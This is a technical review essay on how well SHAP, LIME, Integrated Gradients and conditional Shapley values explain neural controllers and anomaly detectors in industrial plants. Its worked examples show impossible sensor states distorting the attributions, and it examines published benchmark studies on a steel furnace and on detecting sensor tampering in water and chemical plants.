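Bezold and colleagues explained their control network directly, without a surrogate. The network sets the output of three 30 kW compressors, one of them fixed-speed, that supply a tool factory through about 5 m³ of storage. They trained it in a simulator fitted to two weeks of factory measurements. On a representative day, the compressors used about 4% less energy with the network than with the installed controller.

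The controller reads the air pressure, the current level of each compressor, and a forecast of demand for the next one, three or five five-second steps. The configuration with three compressors and three forecast values, called 3C3F, has seven inputs. The simulator's mass balance links these inputs. If supply falls short of demand by 0.05 m³ per second for one step, the pressure drops by 5%, or 0.4 bar at 8 bar. The controller therefore has to match supply to demand within a few steps, so in operation the compressor levels follow demand. Successive forecast values are also likely to be similar, because they are only five seconds apart.

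To compute SHAP values, Bezold and colleagues used 1,024 "randomly sampled states" as background data and explained 120 others. They do not say how they sampled the states, even in the appendix. If the states came from simulated operation, each was realistic until SHAP mixed it with another. If each input was drawn separately, most states in both sets were unrealistic from the start. For example, three forecasts drawn independently between 0 and 1 fall within 0.1 of one another 3% of the time, and five do so 0.05% of the time. SHAP values for such states can be correct, but they explain decisions that the controller will rarely make.

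Bezold and colleagues compared the SHAP values with gradients, which measure how much the action changes when one reading changes very slightly. They computed gradients at 800 "random input states" and averaged their sizes. The two methods mostly agreed, with pressure first and the nearest forecast second. Bezold and colleagues call this "robust evidence" that these inputs govern the controller.

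How much we can conclude from the agreement depends on where the gradients were computed. Controller S, for example, responds strongly only when x1 is well above x2, so gradients computed elsewhere would miss that response.

| States used | Average gradient size (x1, x2) | Average SHAP size (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| Only (0,0) and (2,2) | 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 2 |
| All four combinations, equally often | 3, 2.75 | 3, 2 |

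At the two real states, the gradients contradict SHAP, which would alert an engineer to the problem. When the sample includes the impossible states, the gradients also reflect the violent response there, and both methods rank x1 first. Agreement between SHAP and gradients is therefore useful evidence if the gradients come from states recorded in operation, but much weaker evidence if both methods use artificial states. The compressor study's finding that pressure matters most is still believable, because holding the pressure in range is the controller's main task and all four configurations gave the same result.

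In 3C3F, SHAP gave the level of compressor 1 more importance on average than the nearest forecast, while the gradients ranked that forecast above all three compressor levels. Bezold and colleagues suggest that interactions between inputs in the more complex configurations made the compressor levels matter more. That could be a real effect. If the controller starts or stops a machine at a threshold, its gradient is close to zero on both sides, so SHAP can capture a switch that gradients miss. But interactions also make SHAP sensitive to impossible combinations of inputs, as with controller S.

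Another of their results fits the second reading but doesn't prove it. They computed SHAP values for a 3C3F controller after only five rounds of training, when it could not yet do its job. The level of compressor 1 ranked first, above even the pressure. Bezold and colleagues attribute this to noise or to the network's random starting weights, and conclude that attributions mean little until a controller is competent. But training corrects a network only in the states that occur during training, so some of the starting pattern may survive in other states, even in a competent controller. Repeating the SHAP calculation with states recorded in operation, and with several controllers trained from different starting weights, would help distinguish the two explanations.

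The compressor levels may also have scored low because Bezold and colleagues added up the attributions for all three compressors' set-points. If a high level on compressor 1 makes the controller lower that machine's set-point by 0.3 and raise another's by 0.3, the total is zero, even though the input has changed how the machines share the load. Bezold and colleagues acknowledge that low SHAP values do not prove the levels are unimportant, and propose further study.

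Some of their tests deliberately used artificial inputs. In one, they fixed the pressure and swept the demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor to see whether the controller responded sensibly. This is a reasonable use of unlikely states because it shows directly what the controller does in them and doesn't present the result as the reason for an ordinary action. A later test is harder to interpret. They made the pressure rise and fall in waves, held demand and all other inputs fixed, and computed SHAP values at each step. But under the simulator's own mass balance, the pressure can move in only one direction when supply and demand are constant.

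The network has a memory unit that carries information from one step to the next, so its action can depend on earlier readings as well as the current seven inputs. An isolated, randomly sampled state has no history, and Bezold and colleagues do not say what the memory contained when they computed the attributions.

They conclude that the controller is physically plausible and a promising candidate for real use, but add that safety-critical systems need more research on rare and adversarial situations. The energy saving and the direct tests support part of that conclusion without relying on SHAP.

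### Water levels, tracking errors and a language model

Kim and colleagues used a standard control problem in which two pumps feed four tanks, and the two upper tanks drain into the two lower ones. The controller must hold the lower tanks at target levels, or set-points, which change every 800 seconds. Its inputs are all four levels and, for each lower tank, a tracking error, which is the difference between the level and its set-point. The set-point is not an input, so the controller can only infer it from the level and the error together.

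This means a level cannot change while its error stays the same unless the set-point also changes. For example, a lower tank with a level of 0.20 and a set-point of 0.40 has an error (set-point minus level) of 0.20. In a background state, the tank is at its set-point of 0.50.

| State | Level | Error | Implied set-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Background | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
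| Error kept, level replaced | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Level kept, error replaced | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Kim and colleagues drew set-points between 0.1 and 0.5, and levels in their simulator range from 0 to 0.6. In the third state, the controller would therefore have to fill the tank to a level that it cannot reach. The fourth state is possible, but it describes a tank that has a different target and needs no correction. Defining the error the other way round gives the same set-points.

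Such states are common just after a set-point change. If the background states are all on target, with levels spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.5, keeping an error of 0.20 implies a set-point above 0.5 in half of them and above 0.6 in a quarter. When the error is close to zero, the substitutions imply ordinary set-points. The explanation is therefore least reliable when the controller makes its largest moves, which is when an operator is most likely to ask for one. Kim and colleagues' published example question is about t = 4,020 seconds, 20 seconds after a scheduled set-point change.

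This problem affects every term of the Shapley formula for a level's attribution. Each term compares the average action with and without the level among the known inputs. One of these averages always combines a level and an error from different moments. It is the average with the level if the error is unknown, and the average without the level if the error is known.

Kim and colleagues used DeepSHAP, which compares each network unit's activity at the present state with its activity at the background states. It does not run the network on mixed states, so it can miss some off-manifold behaviour, such as a sudden bend at an impossible state. If controller S is a network with one hidden unit for its extra term, that unit is inactive at both (0,0) and (2,2), and DeepSHAP gives attributions of 0.5 and 0.5. These are wrong as estimates of S's marginal Shapley values, which are 3 and −2, but they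 describe S in normal running better than those values do. For R, which has no such unit, DeepSHAP gives 3 and −2, so its attributions still depend on how training happened to divide the weight between coupled inputs.

The choice of inputs also affects the explanation, even when the controller's behaviour is fully known. For example, a simple controller might set a pump voltage to 10 times the error. Its action is 2 at the present state in the table. If the level and set-point both average 0.30 in the background data and the error averages 0, the average action is 0.

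If the controller's inputs are the level and the error, the error receives an attribution of 2 and the level receives 0. An engineer could rewrite the same controller as 10 × set-point − 10 × level, so that its inputs are the level and the set-point. The set-point then receives 1 for being 0.10 above average, and the level receives 1 for being 0.10 below average. Both versions always send the pump the same voltage, but the first explanation doesn't show whether someone raised the set-point or the tank ran low, which an operator would care about.

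A language model, GPT-4.1, turned the DeepSHAP results into prose. When asked which variable contributed most at t = 4,020, it answered that tank 2's error had a strong positive effect of 5.8 on the first pump and that tank 1's error had the largest effect on the second, −1.35. It added that the controller was mainly adjusting the first pump to correct tank 2's deviation and the second to correct tank 1's. The answer did not give the baseline for these numbers, and Kim and colleagues do not state which background data they used.

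Their instructions to the language model make such omissions likely. The instructions described the plant, told the model to relate the results to the plant's behaviour, and limited the reply to 200 tokens, roughly 150 words. Given that description, a language model can probably find a physical reason for almost any ranking, so a plausible reply is weak evidence that the ranking is right. Kim and colleagues also note that they corrected an error in their SHAP code after producing the figure in the main text. The numbers changed slightly and the leading variables stayed the same, but an operator who saw only the prose could not have noticed the error.

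Kim and colleagues measured how accurately the software understood questions. With GPT-4.1, it chose the right kind of explanation for about 97% of 90 test questions. They judged the explanations themselves qualitatively, from examples, and called them accurate and intuitive. They did not compare the attributions with a known correct answer.

They chose the four tanks because the levels are strongly coupled, and several of their other tools account for this coupling. For example, when a user asks why the first pump did not run at 2.5 volts and the second at 7.5 volts for 200 seconds, the software runs the simulator with those voltages and plots the result, so the levels it shows follow the same physics as the rest of the simulation.

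## How accurate are SHAP and LIME when the right answer is known?

None of the controller studies described so far compared its attributions with a known right answer, and no published study appears to do this for a plant controller. The industrial studies that do have a known right answer cover predictors, which estimate a quantity such as the carbon content of steel, and anomaly detectors, which raise an alarm when readings look wrong. These models use the same kinds of coupled sensors as a controller, but the error rates of their explanations don't directly apply to controllers.

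The right answer can describe the model or, as in Hooker and colleagues' simulations, the process that generated the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts loan applicants, who want to know why a model made its prediction, with biologists, who use a model to learn about causes in living cells. The industrial studies mostly use a right answer about the plant, because that is easier to establish. An explanation can therefore score badly for reasons other than impossible sensor combinations, for example because the model learned the plant poorly.

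### Sensitivities in a steel furnace

Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, tested SHAP and LIME on a simulated electric arc furnace. They varied the arc power, two oxygen flows, and the rates at which carbon, ferromanganese and solids enter the furnace. They also recorded the temperatures of the liquid metal and slag, and two measures of the slag's composition. Their models used these data to predict the share of carbon in the finished steel. The simulation produced about 10,000 samples.

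The right answer was the gradient of the simulated carbon share with respect to each input. Kantz and colleagues converted the simulator so that they could calculate these gradients automatically. They then trained a linear regression, a set of neural networks and a set of boosted decision trees (LightGBM) on the samples, with increasing amounts of noise. They explained the models' predictions for samples they had held back.

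To score an explanation, they multiplied each attribution by the value of its input and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. They did the same to the true gradients. The score was 1 minus the mean squared difference between the two sets, so a perfect explanation scores 1. To find what a worthless explanation would score, they fed random inputs to trained models and also trained models on random data. Most of these scores were close to 0.55.

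SHAP and LIME did not recover the furnace's true sensitivities. Methods based on the model's gradients did much better, especially when they averaged the gradient over ten similar samples.

Impossible states could have contributed to this. The slag temperature depends on the furnace settings, so SHAP and LIME may have combined a high arc power with slag from a much cooler run. However, both methods also failed on a toy problem that had no coupling at all. It had two inputs, a and b, which Kantz and colleagues drew independently between −5 and 5, and its output was

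f(a, b) = k₁a² + k₂b² + k₃ab + k₄a + k₅b + k₆,

with random coefficients between 0 and 1. Every combination of a and b in that range can occur, so SHAP's substitutions produce no off-manifold states. SHAP and LIME still missed the true sensitivities, even without noise.

The scoring rule explains much of this failure. With only two inputs, the rescaling turns one number into 0 and the other into 1, so the score is the share of samples in which the explanation ranks the inputs correctly. For the simpler function f = a + b, the gradients are both 1, and the exact Shapley values are a and b because both inputs average zero. After the multiplication, the gradients become a and b, while the Shapley values become a² and b². At a = −4 and b = 1, b ranks first by gradient and a ranks first by Shapley value. The two rankings agree only when a + b is positive, which happens in half the samples. Exact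 Shapley values would therefore score 0.5, the same as guessing.

The same thing happens with f = k₁a² + k₂b². For the full formula, the score that exact Shapley values get depends on the coefficients. Multiplying by the input value makes sense for a gradient, because slope times value is roughly a contribution, but a Shapley value is already a contribution.

The furnace settings are rates and powers, which are not negative, so signs should cause less trouble there. The two quantities still differ, because an input at its average value gets a Shapley value close to zero however steep its gradient is, as happened to the feed temperature in Pathak and colleagues' reactor. Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their metric favours methods that measure sensitivity. Their results are a good reason not to read SHAP values as sensitivities, but they don't show how much harm impossible states do.

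The models' errors also affect the scores in this kind of test. As noise made the predictions worse, the gradient methods' scores fell too, because an explanation that accurately describes an inaccurate model will misdescribe the furnace.

### Tampered sensors in water and chemical plants

A larger study used a more concrete right answer, the signal that an attacker had overwritten. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) studied detectors for attacks on industrial control systems (ICS). They used 47 real attacks on SWaT and WADI, two testbeds in Singapore for water treatment and water distribution, respectively. In each attack, the testbed's operators replaced one or more sensor or actuator values for a fixed time and recorded how the plant reacted. Fung and colleagues added 89 manipulations of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical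 plant that researchers often use as a test problem.

They trained five kinds of detector. Two are statistical and model each signal separately. The other three are neural networks (CNN, GRU and LSTM) that predict the next value of every signal from the previous 50 time steps. The detector raises an alarm if the average prediction error exceeds a threshold.

The simplest way to find the overwritten signal is to rank all signals by prediction error. Fung and colleagues compared this with eight attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME. LIME did worse than SHAP in a preliminary test, so they left it out and tested three methods on the attacks: SHAP, saliency maps (the gradient multiplied by the input) and LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security models. They measured how far down the ranking the overwritten signal appeared, as a fraction of all signals. A value of 0.2 means that the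 signal was on average 20% of the way down, and random ranking would give about 0.5.

| Method | Rank at the moment of the alarm | Rank with data from the start of the manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.14–0.19 | 0.15–0.18 |
| Saliency map | 0.22–0.26 | 0.15–0.19 |
| SHAP | 0.19–0.22 | 0.14–0.17 |
| LEMNA | 0.24–0.25 | 0.08–0.11 |

The ranges cover the three neural networks. At the moment of the alarm, SHAP was much better than chance but worse than the simple error ranking for all three. Even the error ranking put the overwritten signal first in only 24% to 39% of the detected manipulations.

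The timing of the alarm had a large effect on SHAP's accuracy. If the alarm comes within the first 50 time steps, the detector's input window still contains mostly normal data, so SHAP has little abnormal data to analyze. If it comes after 100 steps, the rest of the plant has had time to react. In one attack on SWaT, the attacker raised the reading of a chemical sensor, which made the plant shut down its reverse osmosis sequence. The GRU detector raised its alarm more than 100 seconds later, when many other signals had also become abnormal. For the CNN, SHAP's average rank was 0.28 for early alarms, 0.11 for alarms between 50 and 99 steps, and 0.18 for later ones. The middle group contains only ten manipulations, but the other two networks show the same pattern.

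The right-hand column of the table uses a window that starts when the manipulation starts. This improved SHAP's ranking, but only to about the level of the error ranking. An operator could not choose this window during an attack, because nobody would know yet when the attack began. The window could still help in a later investigation, since SHAP did almost as well on manipulations the detectors had missed, while the error ranking became far worse.

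The errors in late explanations come from coupling, but not necessarily from impossible states. The other sensors recorded real changes, because the plant was responding to a false reading. Even a method that used only states from the plant's records would have to separate the original change from its consequences.

The way Fung and colleagues adapted SHAP could add to this problem. SHAP explains one output at a time, so they applied it to the network's prediction for the signal with the largest error. Once a disturbance has spread, that signal may be downstream of the one the attacker changed.

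Accuracy also depended on the type of signal. With the window at the start of the manipulation, SHAP's average rank for the CNN was 0.06 for actuators with a continuous range, 0.18 for sensors and 0.28 for on/off actuators. Fung and colleagues suggest that the methods do badly on on/off actuators because they treat "on" and "off" as ordinary numbers. Impossible states may also contribute, for example if SHAP combines a closed valve with a full flow through it, but the study did not test this. Small manipulations were harder to attribute than large ones.

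Slow changes were even harder to detect and explain. In five simulated cases, Fung and colleagues compared a constant false value with a reading that drifted to the same level. The CNN took an average of 1,232 seconds to detect the drift, compared with 200 seconds for the constant value. SHAP's rank was also worse for the drift, at 0.36 compared with 0.22. Five cases is a small sample, but real thermometers also tend to go wrong by drifting.

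The preliminary test gives the best evidence on how much of the explanations' error comes from impossible states. Fung and colleagues took a window of normal data and treated the network's own prediction as the true next state, so that the prediction error was zero. They then shifted only one signal, by two standard deviations, which creates an impossible state if that signal is coupled to others. With the CNN on SWaT, SHAP gave the shifted signal an average rank of 2.6, compared with 16.4 when signals were ranked by prediction error.

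An impossible combination of inputs did not by itself prevent SHAP from finding the altered signal. This suggests that the plant's reaction and the timing of the alarm caused much of the error in the real attacks. But the test is easy, because only one signal changes and the answer is a rank rather than an amount. SHAP also did not beat the error ranking on the Tennessee Eastman process, which has many feedback loops, and the test can't show whether those loops were the reason.

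These results are also harder to apply to controllers because they involve attacks. During an attack, one reading is false, so the state being explained may itself be impossible. In that case, the detector actually received an impossible input, and its response to that input is part of what needs explaining. When a controller runs normally, the state is real, and the only impossible inputs are those SHAP or LIME creates by substituting values.

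Combining methods helped because they failed in different situations. Fung and colleagues averaged the scores from the prediction error, the saliency map and LEMNA, but did not include SHAP. The prediction error was most useful for sensors and soon after a manipulation began, while the other two improved as the window filled with abnormal data and did better on continuous actuators. Giving those two more weight for actuators improved the average further. The combination outperformed each method alone at most time steps and worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm.

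Fung and colleagues also asked seven people who work with control systems how accurate an explanation must be. The seven gave a list of 10 signals out of 34 an average rating of 4.3 out of 5 if it omitted the culprit 5% of the time, and 1.6 if it did so 40% of the time. The combined method's error rate was closer to 20%, which they rated 2.9.

### Technicians' labels and a disagreement between methods

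Technicians can also supply the right answer. In *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022), technicians marked the readings that mattered for diagnosing two faults, one in a building's ventilation unit and one in an aircraft engine's fuel system. Sipple and Youssef then used the same detector to compare SHAP and LIME with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline state to the current one.

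| Explanation | Error, ventilation unit (12 readings) | Error, aircraft (16 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| SHAP | 13.1% | 7.4% |
| LIME | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| No blame for any reading | 8.3% | 6.3% |

The last row follows from Sipple and Youssef's definition of error, the average difference per reading between the attribution and the technicians' label. The labels for each fault add up to 1, so a blank explanation has an error of 1/12 or 1/16. SHAP and LIME did worse than a blank explanation on both faults, and Integrated Gradients did only slightly better. The measure therefore gives a high error to any method that spreads blame widely. Sipple and Youssef also chose a nearby normal state as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, which may explain some of its advantage. Two faults are also too few to isolate the effect of impossible states.

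In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) compared Integrated Gradients with SHAP on a neural network that identifies which fault has occurred in the Tennessee Eastman process from 41 measurements and 12 control signals. They averaged each method's attributions over the first 100 samples after each fault began. There was no right answer to score against, so they judged the results by their knowledge of the process.

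SHAP and Integrated Gradients agreed on most faults. When the temperature of the reactor's cooling water varied, both pointed to the reactor temperature, the temperature of the water leaving the reactor, and the cooling water flow. These three signals are closely linked by physics and control. SHAP ranked the reactor temperature first, but Integrated Gradients ranked the cooling water flow first.

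SHAP and Integrated Gradients differed on four faults. In one, the composition of a feed stream varied at random. SHAP gave its highest scores to the compressor's work and the temperature of the separator's cooling water, while Integrated Gradients gave its highest to the temperature and flow of the reactor's cooling water. Gravanis and colleagues think SHAP may be more informative here, because the two signals it scored highest departed further from normal and they expect the largest departures close to a fault's cause. But a signal can move far from normal and still have little influence on the network. Neither method gave a high score to the measured composition of the reactor feed, which is arguably the closest measurement to the fault.

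Impossible states could produce a disagreement like this. In the two-temperature example, Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from (0,0) to (2,2), which does not pass near the impossible state (2,0). With (0,0) as the only comparison state, Integrated Gradients gives attributions of 1 and 1 for controller S, while SHAP gives 6 and −4. Different baselines or ordinary nonlinearity could also make the methods disagree, and Gravanis and colleagues do not state which baseline or background data they used.

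### Varying the coupling and nothing else

The most direct way to measure the effect of impossible states would be to keep one controller fixed, change how tightly the plant's sensors are coupled, and compare the explanations. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The closest work is on predictors rather than controllers. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) provides artificial datasets that let researchers set the correlation between inputs and calculate some measures of accuracy exactly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that rankings of inputs became less stable as correlation rose, but it used newly trained models for each run, as Hooker and colleagues did. Such experiments do not separate the effect of correlation on training from its effect on the explanation.

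For controllers, *XRL-Bench* (2024) compares explanations of reinforcement-learning policies, but without a known right answer. Some of its scores measure how much the output changes when the inputs that an explanation ranks as important are perturbed. With coupled sensors, these perturbations can also create impossible states. In controller S, lowering x2 from 2 to 0 raises the action from 2 to 11, while lowering x1 instead reduces it only to 1. The test would rate x2 as nine times as important as x1, although S responds equally to both in normal operation.

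For their grinding machine, Darm and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between a fast gradient-based version of SHAP and KernelSHAP for all but one of the single-valued inputs. The fast version therefore calculates nearly the same numbers as KernelSHAP, but this agreement does not show that the numbers describe normal operation.

An experiment on coupling would also have to allow for sampling noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that KernelSHAP and LIME can give different attributions when run twice on the same input, and it measures this variation before testing anything else. For KernelSHAP, the problem mainly affects controllers with more than 11 inputs, because its default number of samples is enough to cover every coalition when there are 11 or fewer.

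The researchers would also have to define the right answer in advance, as controller S shows. Suppose we leave S unchanged but weaken the coupling in the two-temperature plant until all four combinations of readings are equally common.

| | Coupled plant | Uncoupled plant |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 1 | 3.5 |
| v(x1) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| v(x2) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| v(both) | 2 | 2 |
| Attribution of x1 | 3 | 1.75 |
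| Attribution of x2 | −2 | −3.25 |

The negative attribution of x2 becomes larger when the coupling is removed, so its size doesn't show how misleading it is. In the uncoupled plant, the state (2,0) occurs a quarter of the time and S responds to it with 11, so a high x2 often prevents a large action. A high x2 never has this effect in the coupled plant. SHAP is therefore wrong about the coupled plant only if the right answer has to describe how the controller behaves in states that the plant can reach.

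## What do conditional Shapley values repair, and what do they hide?

Conditional Shapley values describe a controller only by its actions in states that the plant can reach. They use the same Shapley formula as before with a different value function. When the readings in coalition S are known, v(S) is the controller's average action over the plant states that share those readings:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

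where f is the controller, X is a state that occurs in operation, and x_S are the present values of the known readings. The missing readings therefore always come from states that agree with the known ones.

In the two-temperature plant, x1 = 2 occurs only in the state (2,2). When x1 is 2, x2 must also be 2, so the calculation never has to run the controller on (2,0). The calculation for controller S, whose output of 11 at (2,0) caused the earlier problem, changes as follows.

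| Known readings | States used, marginal | v, marginal | States used, conditional | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) and (2,2) | 1 | (0,0) and (2,2) | 1 |
| x1 | (2,0) and (2,2) | 6.5 | (2,2) | 2 |
| x2 | (0,2) and (2,2) | 1.5 | (2,2) | 2 |
| both | (2,2) | 2 | (2,2) | 2 |

The conditional attribution of x1 is ½ × (2 − 1) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 0.5, and x2 gets the same. Controller S now has attributions of 0.5 and 0.5, as Q does, instead of 3 for the first thermometer and a misleading −2 for the second.

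Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show why this works in general in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If a few hidden causes drive many inputs, the inputs obey constraints, such as x1 − x2 = 0 in the two-temperature plant. Adding a term that is zero whenever the constraints hold doesn't change a model's behaviour on real data. Controller R, for example, is Q plus 2.5(x1 − x2). Such terms change the marginal values, but conditional values are the same for every model that agrees on the real data.

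Conditional Shapley values also make explanations harder to manipulate. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal importance of sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero. An auditor who relied on the marginal value would have concluded that the network no longer depended on sex. The conditional values were similar for the two networks.

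The data in another of their experiments resemble readings from a plant with failed sensors. They generated 10,000 records of 20 readings each. In 99% of the records, all 20 readings were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five readings copied the opposite value. A tree-based anomaly detector learned to separate the two groups perfectly. An explanation of an anomaly counted as correct if its five largest attributions went to the five contradictory readings. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the anomalies when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was the most. Conditional values failed far less often. The marginal calculation had combined readings from records with different hidden values, which created new anomalies that it attributed to ordinary readings.

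Frye and colleagues could sample from the exact distribution because they had defined it themselves. Their records also contained about a hundred failures of the kind they were explaining. If a plant's records contain no such failure, no stored state matches a coalition that includes both healthy and failed readings, so v(S) has no clear value for that coalition.

### Credit for a sensor that the controller never reads

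Suppose a fourth controller, P, runs the two-temperature plant with the formula u = x1, which ignores the second thermometer. Its action is 0 at (0,0) and 2 at (2,2), so in operation it behaves exactly like Q, R and S. Its conditional attributions are therefore also 0.5 and 0.5, which gives half the credit to a sensor that P does not read.

The reason is that a conditional v(S) measures what the readings in S reveal about the output. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) points out that, for someone who knows only those readings, the conditional average is the guess of the output with the smallest expected squared error. A person who learns that x2 is 2 can infer that x1 is 2 and that P's action is 2. The second thermometer is therefore as informative about the action as the first, even if it isn't wired to the controller.

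The four controllers respond very differently if a thermometer drifts. The table gives the change in each controller's action when the plant is at (2,2) and a calibration error raises one reading by half a degree.

| Controller | Conditional attributions (x1, x2) | Marginal attributions (x1, x2) | Change if x1 drifts by +0.5 | Change if x2 drifts by +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: x1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
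| Q: (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| R: 3x1 − 2x2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3, −2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| S: Q plus a term for x1 far above x2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3, −2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

These differences matter to an engineer. Controller Q averages two thermometers, so an error in one has half its effect. P depends on one thermometer, and R triples that thermometer's error. A technician who sees 0.5 and 0.5 for P might disconnect the first thermometer for calibration, believing that the second supports half of the action, and leave the controller with no temperature reading.

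Conditional values cannot show any of this, because a drifted state such as (2.5, 2) is off-manifold. Its two readings differ, and conditional values do not depend on what the controller does when the readings differ. They also hide the hazard in controller S. If the first thermometer drifted by 1.5 degrees, S would raise its action from 2 to 7.75, while Q would raise it to 2.75.

Marginal values do better for three of the four controllers. P, Q and R are linear and both readings are one degree above their averages, so each marginal attribution equals the reading's coefficient, and a half-degree drift in that reading changes the output by half that amount. For S, halving the attribution gives a change of 1.5, but the actual change is 0.25. R and S have the same attributions, 3 and −2, so an engineer could not detect this error from the attributions alone.

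Conditional Shapley values become even less informative with more duplicate sensors. If ten thermometers always match, any one reading is enough to predict the controller's action, so each thermometer gets a tenth of the credit, whether the controller averages all ten or reads only one.

### How the credit shifts as the coupling tightens

The two-temperature plant is an extreme case because its readings match perfectly. A linear controller with two inputs shows what happens at lower correlations. Its action is w1x1 + w2x2, and the readings x1 and x2 follow a joint Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with correlation r. The readings are standardised, so 0 is the average and 2 is two standard deviations above it.

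If only x1 is known, the best guess of x2 is r·x1. The value function is then 0 for no known readings, (w1 + r·w2)x1 for x1 alone, and (w2 + r·w1)x2 for x2 alone. Averaging over the two orders gives

φ1 = ½[(w1 + r·w2)x1 + w1(x1 − r·x2)].

The first term is what x1 contributes when it comes first, including what we can infer from it about x2. The second is what x1 adds when x2 is already known. Swapping the subscripts gives φ2. For P, w1 is 1 and w2 is 0, so φ2 is ½·r·x2. If r is 0.95 and both readings are 2, the sensor that P doesn't read gets an attribution of 0.95 out of a total of 2.

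| Correlation r | P: x1 and x2 | R: x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 0 | 6 and −4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 3.5 and −1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 and 0.8 | 2 and 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 and 0.95 | 1.25 and 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 and 0.99 | 1.05 and 0.95 |

The unread sensor gets some credit as soon as the readings are correlated, and its share grows steadily towards a half as the correlation rises. A sensor that the controller does use can also get no credit. R subtracts twice the second reading from its action, but at a correlation of 0.8 that reading gets an attribution of zero, because what it reveals about x1 raises the expected action by exactly as much as the subtraction lowers it.

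When both readings are at 2, the gap between the two attributions is 2(1 − r)(w1 − w2). The difference in coefficients, w1 − w2, distinguishes one controller from another here, and the factor 1 − r shrinks it. For duplicate thermometers with a correlation of 0.99, the gap is only a fiftieth of that difference.

Gnasso found the same effect with estimated values. His test model was 2x1 + x3, and an unused input, x2, had a correlation of 0.8 with x1. He measured importance over the whole dataset, in units of the output's variance. The true conditional importance was 2.72 for x1 and 1.28 for x2, compared with marginal values of 4 and 0. With 500 observations per run, the conditional estimate for x2 was significant in all 60 runs. Collecting more data would make a plant engineer more certain that a sensor the model doesn't use mattered.

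### The argument over which value is right

Since at least 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether to use marginal or conditional Shapley values. Aas and colleagues follow Lundberg and Lee in defining Shapley values conditionally, so they count any difference between KernelSHAP's marginal values and the conditional ones as an error.

The difference can be large enough to reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 measures of a customer's bank balances and transactions. They sorted the inputs into twelve groups of related measures and added up the attributions in each group. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most according to the conditional method lowered it most according to KernelSHAP. Nobody knew the correct attributions for this customer, so Aas and colleagues based their preference for the conditional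 result on simulations.

Frye and colleagues also argue that marginal values don't amount to a controlled study of how a network uses each input, because the network is "potentially wildly misbehaved" on inputs unlike its training data. Controller S is an example.

The main objection to conditional values, which controller P illustrates, is that they can credit inputs the model never uses. Chen and colleagues report in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, and Sundararajan and Najmi raised this objection independently.

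Sundararajan and Najmi turned this into a formal requirement called Dummy. If changing an input never changes the model's output, whatever the other inputs are, that input must get zero. Shapley's original theory has a rule with nearly the same name, but it assigns zero to a player who never changes the value function v(S). The second thermometer is a dummy under Sundararajan and Najmi's definition because P's formula does not contain it, but not under Shapley's, because learning x2 raises the conditional v from 1 to 2 when nothing else is known. Conditional Shapley values therefore satisfy Shapley's rule but violate Sundararajan and Najmi's.

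According to Gnasso, Janzing and colleagues also make the positive case for marginal values, which is that these values show what happens to the output when someone sets an input by hand. For example, an engineer can send a controller on a test bench any pair of voltages, including 2 on one wire and 0 on the other, because the wires are independent and the physics that ties the temperatures together is in the plant. On this view, (2,0) is a legitimate test of the controller.

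The census experiment shows that the two sides partly disagree about what counts as a fault. The network's output barely responds to the sex column, but conditional values still credit sex because other columns reveal it. Frye and colleagues regard this as a strength. The same property gives credit to the unread thermometer in P. An auditor looking for discrimination wants to know about information that reaches the decision indirectly, whereas a maintenance engineer wants to know which instrument the controller needs.

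Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose, and they tested this on two tasks. For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution, then set the inputs to their averages one at a time, in that order, and recorded how quickly the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

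That result was almost certain in advance because logistic regression is linear on the scale used in the test (the logarithm of the odds). An input's marginal attribution is therefore exactly the change from setting that input to its average. A linear model also has no strange outputs at unusual inputs. The test shows that marginal values suit this purpose for models like P, Q and R, but not whether they suit it for a model like S.

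For the second task, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because the conditional values also credited genes that the regression had dropped.

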